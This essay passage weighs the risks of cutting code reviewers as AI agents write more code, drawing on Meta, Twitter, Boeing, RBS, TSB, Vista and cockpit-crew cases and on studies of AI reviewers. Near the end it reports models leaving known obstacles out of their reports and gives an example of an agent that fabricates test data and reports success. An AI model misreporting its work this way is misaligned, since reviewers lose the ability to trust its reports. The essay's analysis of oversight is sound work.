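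SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) treats the figures as the result of the layoffs. In that account, Meta dismissed 8,000 people, the agents that replaced them caused more incidents, and the remaining staff had to clean up. The dates don't support this, because Bosworth's comparison covers a year and appeared about two weeks after the layoffs, so it mostly describes Meta before them. The comparison is good evidence that agents create more work for the people who check and repair code, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a company then removes some of those people.

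### Why did Zuckerberg stop?

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg called off the second round. Any of three developments by May could have been reason enough: employees were in open revolt, some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its AI spending, and internal data suggested the agents were doing less than executives had hoped.

SmarterArticles and Cornelißen both praise Meta for reading its own data and changing course, but it is unclear whether the data prompted the change. It would be encouraging if it did, because a company could then find out it is cutting too deeply before the damage is done. Bosworth posted his figures after Zuckerberg had made the decision. Zuckerberg may have seen similar numbers earlier, or the warnings from March and April, but he may also have wanted to calm the staff. Six weeks later, on July 2, he told employees that the development of agents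 "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". This fits the explanation that the technology had disappointed him, though a chief executive may also prefer to say that than to say the staff had forced him to back down.

Meta says Project OT was partly scenario planning. It confirms that it considered cutting some teams by 60%, but says it never meant to dismiss 60% of its workforce and instead moved thousands of people to other jobs. It told Reuters that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario. The documents don't contradict this, because large companies do draw up plans they never use.

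Meta has since undone some of the changes. It let some of the reassigned engineers return and paused a program that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. In September, it began asking some staff in the Applied AI division, which had received most of the reassigned employees, whether they would like to be managers again. This offer was voluntary and covered one division, so it is a partial reversal at most, though Tronco presents it as Meta rebuilding its management.

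Orosz notes that Meta laid off about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, then hired enough people to return to its 2022 size by 2025. The earlier cut may have gone too far, or the business may have grown. The failures at Meta, like those at Amazon, have so far been embarrassing but not expensive. Meta reported record revenue and profit in 2026 despite its outages.

### Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and began mass layoffs within days. People who think technology companies are overstaffed often cite what happened next. They usually say that about 80% of the staff left and critics predicted the site would collapse, but it kept running despite some outages.

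They are right that Twitter didn't collapse. Fortune (2023) acknowledged that by February 2023 the breakdown some people had predicted had not yet happened, and the service still runs today as X. Since the company lost four in five of its employees and kept its product online, most of those employees can't have been needed to keep it online from day to day. This counts against the assumption that a deep cut must soon end in disaster, and against the engineers who predicted one at Twitter.

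Staying online is a low standard, though. Fortune also reported that the layoffs had quickly made users less safe, because hate speech increased sharply. It called a new paid verification scheme a gift to people who spread disinformation. Neither problem would show up as an outage. More staff might not have prevented the verification scheme, because Musk, as the owner, could overrule anyone who objected.

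Twitter's workforce also included people who sold advertising and moderated posts, so cutting 80% of the staff did not necessarily mean cutting 80% of the engineers. Musk made the cuts after the purchase had left Twitter with $13 billion of debt, not because of AI. Current coding tools did not exist, so the remaining engineers did not have to check several times as much code produced by agents. As the calculation of review time shows, a smaller team can review as carefully as before if it also accepts fewer changes. Twitter is good evidence that a large technology company can have more people than it needs to keep its service running, but much weaker evidence that a company can cut that deeply while its tools triple the number of changes.

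### How far can three cases go?

We can't know what would have happened if Amazon had kept the 30,000 employees it cut, or if Meta had adopted agents without moving its engineers. Within a few months, Meta also laid people off, reassigned others, reorganized its teams, recorded its employees' keystrokes and greatly increased its use of agents, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) describes an increasingly unhappy workforce that had been through frequent layoffs since early 2025. Unhappy engineers may review less carefully even if they have plenty of time.

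The press also covers failures more than it does companies where nothing happened. Suppose 100 large companies make deep cuts, and ten of them have a serious failure within a year. Another 100 keep their staff, and seven of them have one. Reporters will probably connect the first ten failures to the cuts and have no reason to mention staffing in the other seven. Readers then hear about ten companies that cut too deeply, although the cuts explain only about three of the failures. Executives create the opposite bias when they advertise a cut that has gone well so far, as Jack Dorsey has done at Block.

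Amazon and Meta could learn much more from their own records than outsiders can from the news. Both have many teams, and some lost far more engineers than others. Suppose serious incidents rose from 10 to 14 a month in teams that lost a third of their engineers, and from 10 to 12 in teams that used the same AI tools but lost nobody. The tools and everything else that affected both groups would account for two of the four extra incidents a month, and the cut for the other two. This comparison would be better evidence than anything either company has published, though it would mislead if managers had cut mainly from teams that were already in trouble, or from those that seemed safest.

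## What do earlier outsourcing and automation show?

The cuts at Amazon and Meta are so recent that outsiders can only guess at most of their effects. But companies have for decades been replacing the people who do and check their work with suppliers or machines. Some of these older cases are easier to judge because investigators have seen internal records or researchers have compared thousands of pieces of work.

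### Boeing's suppliers

*Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), which a Boeing engineer presented at an internal conference, argued that the company was giving too much of its work to suppliers. Hart-Smith believed that outsourcing gives suppliers the profit but leaves the company with the risk. His main example was the DC-10, an airliner made by Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of Boeing. Douglas bought much of the aircraft from suppliers, and according to Hart-Smith, they made all the profits while Douglas paid for all the cost overruns. An aircraft assembler has to rescue a supplier in trouble, because one missing part can stop the whole production line.

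Buying a part also creates new work. The company has to write a more precise specification than its own staff would need, because colleagues can sort out an omission without involving lawyers. It also has to send people to the supplier to check quality and help with technical problems. Only engineers who understand how to make the part can do this well, and Hart-Smith asked where the next generation of these engineers would come from if the company no longer made anything similar.

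He thought company accounts hid these costs. Suppose a factory makes ten parts, each costing $8 million a year in labor and materials. Its accountants divide a further $20 million of overhead, such as management and quality control, equally among the parts, so each appears to cost $10 million. A supplier offers to make one for $9 million, and the company accepts. It saves $8 million but pays the supplier $9 million and spends $500,000 checking the supplier's work, so it is $1.5 million worse off.

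The accounts show a saving of $1 million, because they add the cost of checking to the overhead of the nine parts that the factory still makes. Those parts now look more expensive, which strengthens the case for buying the next one:

| Parts bought at $9 million each | Apparent cost of each part still made in-house | Real total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $100.0 million |
| 1 | $10.3 million | $101.5 million |
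| 5 | $12.5 million | $107.5 million |
| 9 | $32.5 million | $113.5 million |

If the supplier charged $7 million, the company would gain $500,000 on each part. Hart-Smith accepted that outsourcing can be profitable when a supplier has better machines and enough customers to keep them busy.

AI coding tools could distort a company's accounts in a similar way. The cost of the tools is easy to see, but the cost of the time engineers spend checking the code is hidden in their salaries. As the tools write more code, engineers will have more to check and will appear slower and more expensive.

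Hart-Smith also objected to judging managers by return on net assets, a ratio they can raise by selling factories. Managers can likewise raise gross profit per employee, Block's favorite measure, by cutting staff. Hart-Smith also warned against cutting every department by the same percentage. Suppose a software company's engineers can write 100 changes a week but review only 80. If the company cuts its capacity for both by 10%, it can release only 72. The engineers who write code will then seem to have too little to do, although the company is short of reviewers.

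The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reports that the engineers and managers who heard the lecture liked it, but its message was far from what Boeing's executives thought. Outsourcing remained central to how Boeing worked. Destefani's *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy* reports a Boeing manager's estimate that suppliers provided 65% to 70% of the content of a typical airplane. Boeing had also begun to expect some suppliers to contribute to the design.

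Boeing took this approach furthest with the 787 Dreamliner. The columnist Michael Hiltzik wrote that Boeing wanted its factory near Seattle to bolt together large sections that other companies had designed and built, but some of the pieces did not fit. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the outsourcing undeniably cost Boeing billions. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, an academic analysis of the program, describes the program as the longest-delayed in the company's history. In the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, Hiltzik pointed out that Hart-Smith had warned the company years earlier.

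The link between the outsourcing and the delays is fairly strong, because Hart-Smith described in advance how parts from different suppliers would fail to fit. But nobody knows how late the 787 would have been if Boeing had built more of it itself. Hart-Smith was also an engineer defending the work of engineers, and he offered few figures to support his claims about profits.

### How RBS failed to undo an upgrade

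In June 2012, customers of RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, three British banks in the RBS group, could not rely on their account balances or make some payments. In its *Final Notice* (2014), the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British banks treat their customers, traced the failure to the batch scheduler. This program puts each night's updates to customers' accounts in the right order.

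RBS's technology staff upgraded the scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank on a Sunday. When it ran badly on Monday night, they went back to the old version. They had tested this reversal with the original form of the upgrade, but had installed a modified form that was incompatible with the old version. Their tests had also used too little data to resemble a normal night. Jobs disappeared from the queue, and Ulster Bank was soon starting one day's updates before it had finished the previous day's.

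The failure affected at least 6.5 million people in the UK, about a tenth of the population. Most systems at RBS and NatWest recovered within a week, but Ulster Bank's took until July 10. Most of the damage came from RBS's attempt to undo a bad software change, which teams can often do safely.

Three groups were supposed to notice such risks, and the Financial Conduct Authority found fault with all of them. More than half of the technology division's risk team had joined within the previous two years, and none of its senior managers had a qualification in risk or IT auditing. A second risk team was short of staff and knew little about IT. It did not object when the first team failed to assess the risks of the upgrade. The internal auditors were skilled, but their team was 20% to 40% smaller than those at similar institutions, and in 2011 they had to postpone 30% of their planned IT work.

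More auditors might not have prevented the failure, though. In August 2010, the auditors examined the nightly updates, including the procedure for going back to an older version. They recognized that the updates could fail, but could not fully test the controls because the staff had not documented what they did previously. The auditors left this problem out of their final report. They seem to have known enough to find the weakness, but did not think it serious enough to mention.

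The regulator blamed the failure on weak control of risk. It found that RBS was not spending too little on technology in general, since the bank spent over £1 billion a year on maintaining its systems. Some people have instead blamed RBS's decision to move technology jobs abroad. The regulator's notice does not mention offshoring, where the staff worked or who had left, so it neither supports that explanation nor rules it out. Anyone who uses RBS as an example of a cost cut that backfired needs other evidence.

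The understaffed audit team is the notice's closest example of saving money on checking. RBS paid about £71 million in redress in the UK and £42 million in fines to the Financial Conduct Authority. It paid another £14 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the central bank that supervises the safety of banks, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014). The total was about £127 million.

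Suppose RBS had needed 30 more people to bring its audit team up to strength, at £100,000 each, or £3 million a year. They would have paid for themselves if they had lowered the yearly chance of such a failure by 2.4 percentage points. RBS could not have measured so small a change, and the manager of the 20 engineers faced the same difficulty.

Afterwards, the group spent far more than that on prevention. RBS (2014) reports that it set aside an extra £750 million over three years to make its systems safer and more reliable. It also installed four separate schedulers, so that one failure was less likely to affect several banks.

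### TSB's new platform

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell offered to buy TSB in 2015. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), Sabadell expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a version of its own platform. SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, would build and run it with help from other companies. SABIS had no experience of managing subcontractors in the UK, and TSB had little experience of overseeing a supplier on such a large project.

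TSB set a late 2017 deadline for the move before it knew how much work was involved, then planned backwards from that date. It later called the deadline "deliberately ambitious". When the work fell behind, TSB made a new plan that emphasized testing more, but departed from parts of it to stay on schedule.

One of these departures, in performance testing, proved especially important. The platform had two data centres running side by side so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had intended to test the platform's performance with both running, but a few weeks before the move SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT staff agreed. They saw this as a technical matter, so they did not record the decision or take it to the bank's senior committees.

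TSB switched to the new platform over a weekend in April 2018 and could not go back to the old one. The two data centres had different settings where they should have been identical, and customers' online sessions failed. TSB (2019) calls this a key cause of the scale of the disruption. Lunn (2019) reports in *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, and that the failure cost TSB £330 million. According to the Bank of England, regulators later fined TSB a total of £48.65 million.

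The failure and the fines together cost about £379 million, or 2.4 years of the savings Sabadell had expected. The move could still have paid off if Sabadell had achieved those savings. But TSB could have had most of them without the losses by waiting a few months and testing both data centres.

TSB did carry out other checks. It held nine successful dress rehearsals, tried the platform on more than 1,600 employees, and paid outside experts to examine how it was running the project. Before approving the move, the board considered a 972-page memo, which would take over 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. The board still did not learn that nobody had tested the two data centres together. As with Rasmussen's ferry, no group could see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

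The Prudential Regulation Authority says that testing both centres would have been an opportunity to find some of the faults, but it does not claim that the test would have prevented the disruption. A more critical independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB had moved before anyone had tested the platform properly (White and Withers, 2019, *TSB and parent Sabadell heavily criticised for IT crash*). TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review and said that the evidence it saw at the time had indicated that the platform was ready.

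Much of that evidence came from the supplier. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. The letter relied on confirmations from SABIS's subcontractors, some of which described work they expected to finish rather than work they had finished. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter, but he did not find out whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors' answers.

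The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) imposed a personal fine of £81,620 on Abarca, reduced because he settled early. He had run SABIS's Spanish arm before joining TSB in 2015. The regulator attributed TSB's weak oversight to undue reliance on SABIS as a member of the same group.

The person fined had the authority to ask for more evidence, unlike the reviewer who gets the blame for approving a change after 14 minutes. But the fine was a small financial deterrent. For the manager with the $50,000 bonus, a 1-in-20 yearly chance of a $100,000 fine would cost an average of $5,000 a year. The manager would probably worry more about the publicity and the damage to their career.

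The TSB case is evidence of what happens when a company depends on someone else's work and can't judge that work for itself. It is weak evidence about layoffs, because TSB's problems did not result from dismissing its reviewers. TSB later took direct control of its IT operations. An engineer who approves a change because a coding agent reports that all the tests passed is in a similar position to TSB before that change.

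### Does it matter where people write the code?

Outsourcing usually moves work both to another place and to another company. Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system allowed a study of distance alone, because its few thousand developers were spread across 59 buildings in Asia, Europe and North America but all worked for Microsoft. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) counted the failures in each program file in the six months after Vista's release.

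The researchers classified a file as distributed if at least a quarter of its edits came from outside the place where the person responsible for it worked. Distributed files had about 10% more failures than files written in one place. Files with more developers also tended to have more failures, and adjusting for this almost eliminated the difference. The two kinds of file were about equally complex and had changed about as much, which suggests that distance did not look harmless only because managers had kept the most difficult work in one place.

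The adjustment for the number of developers may hide part of the effect. If writing a file in several places requires more people, and having more people causes more failures, then distance indirectly causes those failures. Bird and colleagues describe an earlier study at the telecommunications company Lucent that had a similar result. Changes that involved several sites took 12.7 days on average, compared with 5 days for changes at a single site. When the Lucent researchers adjusted for the number of people and the size of the change, the difference was no longer significant. They concluded that distance did cause delay, but only indirectly. Even without any adjustment, though, 10% more failures is a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to hire engineers on three continents.

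Microsoft had advantages that a company with an outside supplier may lack. Its sites had used the same tools and procedures for years. On average, one engineer made 49% of the edits to a given file, so there was usually somebody who knew it well. Good quality control can help companies without these advantages. Bird and colleagues cite a study of 42 software projects which found that work spread over more places was of lower quality, but that good quality control greatly reduced the effect.

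Organizational structure seems to have mattered more than distance. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili examined the same operating system and found that measures of the organization behind each part predicted failures. These included how many groups had contributed to the part and how much of the work came from the group responsible for it. A company worried about outsourced or AI-written code might therefore learn more by asking who is responsible for each part than where the code came from.

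Windows Vista shows that people can write reliable software without working in the same place. Microsoft outsourced none of the work, so Vista is not evidence that outsourcing is safe. The study also did not examine what happens when a company employs fewer people.

### The third person in the cockpit

Many airliners once had a flight engineer in the cockpit as well as two pilots. In August 1980, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a new version of the DC-9 for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that this was less safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the government appointed a task force to examine the question after an agreement with the union averted a walkout.

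The task force had three members: John McLucas, the chair; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how they flew as observers in two- and three-person cockpits, tried out a simulator of the new Boeing 767's systems, and held ten days of public hearings. They also brought in experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the outcome.

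Supporters of a third crew member argued that a third person added a margin of safety when the workload suddenly rose, when another aircraft came close, or when a pilot fell ill, though they did not generally claim that flying with two was unsafe. They also thought that manufacturers exaggerated how reliable the automation was. They said the FAA had tested the aircraft with test pilots rather than ordinary airline pilots, and had not tried the worst combinations of problems. Similar criticisms appear in accounts of RBS and TSB.

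Manufacturers, airlines and many other pilots replied that automation had taken over enough of the work for two people to manage the rest. Some argued that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. They said that if radio messages from the airline or trouble in the cabin interrupted the pilots, the airline should stop the interruptions instead of adding a person to deal with them.

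The task force concluded unanimously that two people could fly the new DC-9 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. It thought the same might be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

It could draw on about 15 years of experience, because airlines had flown some jets with two-person cockpit crews since the mid-1960s. By 1980, such aircraft made up 24% of the scheduled US fleet and 42% of its passenger departures. None of the more than four million scheduled US passenger flights that year had a fatal accident. This is weaker evidence for the safety of two-person crews than it sounds, because only about 1.7 million of those flights would have had one. Even if one such flight in a million ended in a fatal accident, there would be an 18% chance of a year with none.

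The longer record was more convincing. Accident rates had fallen sharply as jets with two-person crews became more common. McLucas and colleagues warned that the smaller crews had not necessarily caused the fall, but they had at least not produced a visible rise in accidents.

They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Those who flew with a third crew member doubted two were enough, while those who flew in pairs thought two were just as safe. Software engineers who say their team can't lose anyone may be right, but they may also be judging by what they are used to. The same is true of a founder who has only worked with a small team.

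ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now treats the move to a two-person crew as a change done properly, because the industry first tested it rigorously and proved it safe. The union is less confident about going from two pilots to one. *Single-pilot airline operations* notes that international rules still require at least two pilots on a large passenger aircraft, and that UK law does too. An airline therefore can't decide on its own to drop the second pilot to save money.

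### What went right in the cockpit and wrong at the banks?

The two-person cockpit had a long trial on regular flights with ordinary crews before it became standard. RBS and TSB also tested their changes, but RBS tested a version of the upgrade that it did not install, and TSB tested only half of the system it was about to use. A software company could make the same mistake by trying a smaller team for a few quiet weeks and then expecting it to cope with the busiest month of the year.

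The cases also differ in whether the organization had people who could judge the work and get others to listen. Microsoft had an engineer who knew each part of Vista well. The FAA and the task force had access to pilots and specialists in automation. TSB's staff did not test their supplier's assurances, and one of RBS's risk teams did not understand the systems it was supposed to question. Knowledge was not enough at Boeing or RBS. Hart-Smith's warning did not prevent the 787's problems, and RBS's auditors left their own warning out of the report. RBS's senior technology staff had no seats on its divisional boards, where they might have explained the risks to people who could act on them.

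Finally, the airlines needed outside approval to cut the cockpit crew. The FAA had to agree before they could fly the new DC-9 with two people, and the pilots' union had enough power to get a second opinion. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned TSB early on that a failure could do particular damage to such a new brand, but it did not impose fines until more than four years after customers lost access to their accounts. For the 787, Boeing answered mostly to its customers and shareholders, who found out about the problems when the aircraft were late.

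These conditions are reasonable guesses drawn from a handful of cases. Official inquiries usually follow failures, so the cases leave out banks that relied on suppliers and had no trouble. The cases also don't show which conditions mattered most, because the cockpit had all of them and TSB was weak on several. The conditions still help explain why people can cite outsourcing and automation both for and against cutting staff.

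### How is an AI coding tool different from a supplier or an autopilot?

The history of outsourcing makes AI look worse than it is in one respect, because an AI tool is easier to correct than a supplier. In a cost-cutting study that Hart-Smith took part in, about 90% of the suggestions would have saved money if the changes had cost nothing to make. Most of those one-off costs would have been small if the company had still made the parts itself. An engineer who finds that a coding agent has misunderstood a request can explain the problem and get a new version within minutes, without renegotiating a contract.

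Cockpit automation reduced the work of the crew who remained, so two pilots could do it, and they still fly only one aircraft at a time. AI coding tools, by contrast, have so far given reviewers more to read.

Aircraft also change slowly. A type that is safe with two pilots will probably still be safe with two next year, and every airline that flies it adds to the same accident record. AI companies release new models every few months. A team might find that six reviewers are enough with one model, then switch to another that makes fewer or different mistakes. The team may then need fewer reviewers, or more, and it has no shared record of failures like the one airlines have. For most software, no outside body has to approve the number of reviewers either.

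Mistakes in code can be much harder to see than mistakes in an aircraft part. Workers at final assembly notice when two sections of a fuselage don't fit, but code that sends parcels to the wrong address can work with the rest of the software and pass every test. A company could therefore lose its ability to judge the work without suffering delays like the 787's.

When a company outsources work, the skills still exist at another company. TSB could take back control of its IT operations because it could hire people to run them. A company that wants to rehire code reviewers in ten years may not find them if the whole industry has stopped training junior engineers.

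## Can AI do the checking instead?

If AI can review code as well as the reviewers a company dismisses, the company won't have to look for new ones in ten years. The third claim in the chain, that the remaining engineers check less or check less well, would then hardly matter, because AI would make up the difference. This is the best reason to think the worry is mistaken, and it became much stronger during 2026.

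AI reviewers are cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, carry out 270 reviews for $23.30, or about 9 cents each. The original team of ten could spend 48 minutes on each change. For an engineer who costs $250,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, that time costs $100, which would buy more than 1,000 AI reviews. An AI reviewer also doesn't get bored, so it should avoid the lapses of attention that make people miss rare faults.

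AI reviewers can also find faults that people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed, and gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced them. Human reviewers had let many of these changes through, and the bugs were noticed only later. The best AI reviewer pointed out 64% of those bugs. A manager could fairly argue that such a tool does better than the engineers it replaces.

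### Where a machine can settle the question

In mathematics, AI and a proof-checking program can already do nearly all the checking. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they wrote 13 million lines. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 30 years of full-time work to review them. Nobody had to, because the agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that each step follows logically.

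People did very little of the work. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to work on next. Anthropic writes that people contributed no Lean code except the single line that states the theorem. Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. A code reviewer would object to these leftovers, but they can't make the proof wrong if Lean has accepted every step. Checking by hand is much slower. When Andrew Wiles presented his own proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them found a serious gap.

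Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. If somebody had typed "n greater than 3" by mistake, the agents could have proved that statement and Lean would have accepted the proof, although the statement leaves out cubes and so isn't Fermat's theorem. Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to compare the statement with the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. This was possible because mathematicians already agree on what the theorem says.

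Some software is nearly as easy to specify. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. (Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.) An engineer who rewrites a program to make it faster also has a fairly complete specification, because the new version should give the same answers as the old one. For work like this, a company could leave most of the checking to machines and keep few reviewers.

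### What ordinary software lacks

Most software has no complete statement of what it should do. An online shop that lets customers correct an address after paying might specify that the order must show the new address. An agent could build the feature and prove that it obeys this rule, but the parcel would still go to the old address because the warehouse never checks an address again after printing the label. Somebody would need to know how the warehouse works to add a rule that covers it.

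An AI could suggest some of the missing rules. A current model would probably mention stolen accounts if asked how a thief might abuse the feature. But someone at the shop would still have to decide what to do about stolen accounts. Blocking late address changes on expensive goods would stop some thieves but annoy many honest customers, and the right balance depends on the business.

Tests have the same limitation, because they check only what somebody thought to test. Shen and colleagues used a well-known benchmark of real requests from open-source projects. People had screened its tests for fairness, and other researchers had since written stricter tests for the same requests. Of 14,446 AI-written solutions that passed the original tests, 18.6% failed the stricter ones.

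The stricter tests may also check for more than the request required. Shen and colleagues selected 90 of these solutions and judged 55 to be wrong. In 32 of the 55, the failing test checked for behavior that the request may not have required. The test's designers had taken that behavior from the project's official fix, so whether those 32 are wrong depends on what the developers wanted but had not written down. The researchers reversed 11 of their 90 original verdicts, mostly because a test required a detail that nobody had requested, such as the wording of a message.

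### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Each reviewer could explore a copy of the project but wasn't told that the change contained a bug. It got credit if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source changes. The best result five months earlier had been 47.7%, so the share of bugs missed had fallen by almost half.

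*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports much lower scores. The best review agents found only about a third of its 584 known defects. Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

Shen and colleagues instead asked the AI to approve or reject 90 changes, each of which had passed its original tests. The AI could write and run its own tests. They tried three Claude models at three levels of effort, and every combination approved at least 45% of the wrong changes. More effort helped, with Opus 5.5 approving 67% of them at its lowest setting and 45% at the highest tested.

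| Study | What the AI reviewer had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Find a bug that human reviewers had caught | 79.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Find a bug that human reviewers had missed | 64.2% |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Find a known defect | about 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | Reject a wrong change that had passed its tests | 55% |

The defects in *CR-Bench-v2* come from problems that people reported after the change was merged, so the fairest comparison is with the 64.2%, which is still about twice the *CR-Bench-v2* figure. The two benchmarks may differ in how hard their bugs are, or in the models and instructions they used. A company can't assume that either figure applies to its own code.

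The figures from Yang and colleagues give a rough idea of what a company loses by dismissing its human reviewers. Let h be the share of bugs that people catch in review. The AI alone then catches

0.796h + 0.642(1 − h).

The AI catches more bugs than people do as long as people catch fewer than about 76% of them. If people catch 60%, the AI catches about 73%, and the two together catch 86%. Dismissing the human reviewers would therefore raise the number of bugs that get through from 14 in 100 to 27, even though the AI is the better reviewer.

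The calculation leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and it may overstate the AI's performance. Results fell by up to 25.5% on the private company code, which is the kind most engineers are paid to review. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that depend on other parts of the project, which a reviewer can't recognize from the change alone. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, which coding agents tend to produce. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, but they still conclude that people need to take part in review.

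However, better models have come out since Yang and colleagues finished their tests in July. If the share of bugs missed had kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 15% by now. Shen and colleagues tested newer models in November and got less encouraging results, but they used code changes whose faults had already escaped one set of tests.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything, so a company also needs to know how often the reviewer rejects good code. In Shen and colleagues' study, the models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Most of those complaints were about behavior that the official fix also had.

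Suppose agents write 100 changes that pass their tests and 17 are wrong, which is about the rate in the project that Shen and colleagues studied. Opus 5.5 on its highest tested setting would reject nine of the 17 and approve the other eight. At a false alarm rate of 9%, it would also reject about seven of the 83 good changes. About 9% of the changes it approves would then be wrong, down from 17% before review. That is an excellent return on $9 of reviews, but few companies would want one change in 11 to be wrong in software that handles payments. A person or another agent would also have to sort out the 16 rejected changes, nearly half of which were fine.

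AI reviewers that write comments have a similar problem. *CR-Bench* (2026) describes a trade-off between missing serious defects and giving engineers too many comments they can't use. The team of six in the earlier example has 24 hours a week for review. If an AI made five comments on each of 100 changes, and each comment took two minutes to read, the team would spend almost 17 of those hours reading them.

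Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with help from AI-written reviews. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A coding agent could deal with many of the review comments itself, but somebody would then have to trust its decisions about which ones to ignore.

### Would a second AI reviewer help?

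At 9 cents a review, a company could easily afford to have a second AI check every change. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20% that got past the first, so 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% still get past both.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share p, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that gets past both is

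p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same fault 12% of the time. Adding more copies of the same reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because ten identical reviewers would still miss one fault in five, while ten independent ones would together miss about one in 10 million.

There seems to be no good measurement of how much worse a model is at reviewing code that a similar model wrote. It is reasonable to expect some effect, because two copies of a model learned from the same examples and will tend to misread a request in the same way. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models grading written answers tended to favor their own. They also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely to approve a wrong change if it could recall the project's official fix from its training. Models from different companies have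 probably read much of the same public code, so they may share some of these mistakes.

People and AI appear to miss fairly different bugs. In Yang and colleagues' results, the AI missed about 20% of the bugs people had caught and 36% of those people had missed. If people catch 60% of bugs, the correlation between human and AI misses is only about 0.17. This estimate is rough because the researchers collected the two groups of bugs in different ways. But *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as human ones, also concludes that the two have complementary perspectives. So a person will often be a more useful second reviewer than another copy of the same model, even if the person catches fewer bugs overall.

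Choosing different models won't help if the request leaves something out, because the coding agent and the AI reviewer both work from that request.

### Can the reviewer believe the agent?

A coding agent usually hands over its work with a short account of what it did. Reviewers rely on this account because it is much quicker to read than the code. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers trusted a misleading description of a change.

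The agents' accounts aren't always complete. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the company's own summary of its safety tests, relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

Suppose an agent has to test the address feature with sample records from the warehouse, but the file of records is missing. It makes up some records, runs the tests and reports that they all passed. The report is true, but it doesn't show whether the feature works with the warehouse's real records. A reviewer, human or AI, who reads only the report has no reason to suspect a problem.

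The company can reduce this risk by having a separate system run the tests on a clean copy of the code and show the reviewer the full results. An AI reviewer could also run the code itself. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. When the researchers changed the instructions to encourage more exploration, results improved by up to 5.8% and costs rose by about 10%, so some of this weakness may be easy to fix.

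### Which checking can people hand over?

Maintenance ought to be one of the easier jobs to automate, since the code's behavior can be compared before and after a cleanup. Orosz reports that Anthropic and Linear, which makes software for planning engineering work, are experimenting with agents that fix bugs and clean up old code. The results are better than almost anyone would have expected until recently, but people still have to review the code before it is merged. Caution may partly explain the review, but both companies know the tools well and would gain a great deal from skipping it.

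Part of a reviewer's job is to spot code that works now but will be hard to change later. *Fragments*, a collection of notes on Martin Fowler's website, describes a program that Claude wrote for the developer Mike Mason. The program passed its tests and ran well, but its main file had grown to 2,000 lines, and Claude was using clumsy methods to edit it. When Mason asked for a better structure, Claude produced a sensible one. The difficult part was noticing that the program needed restructuring, though a company could also have an AI check for that every week.

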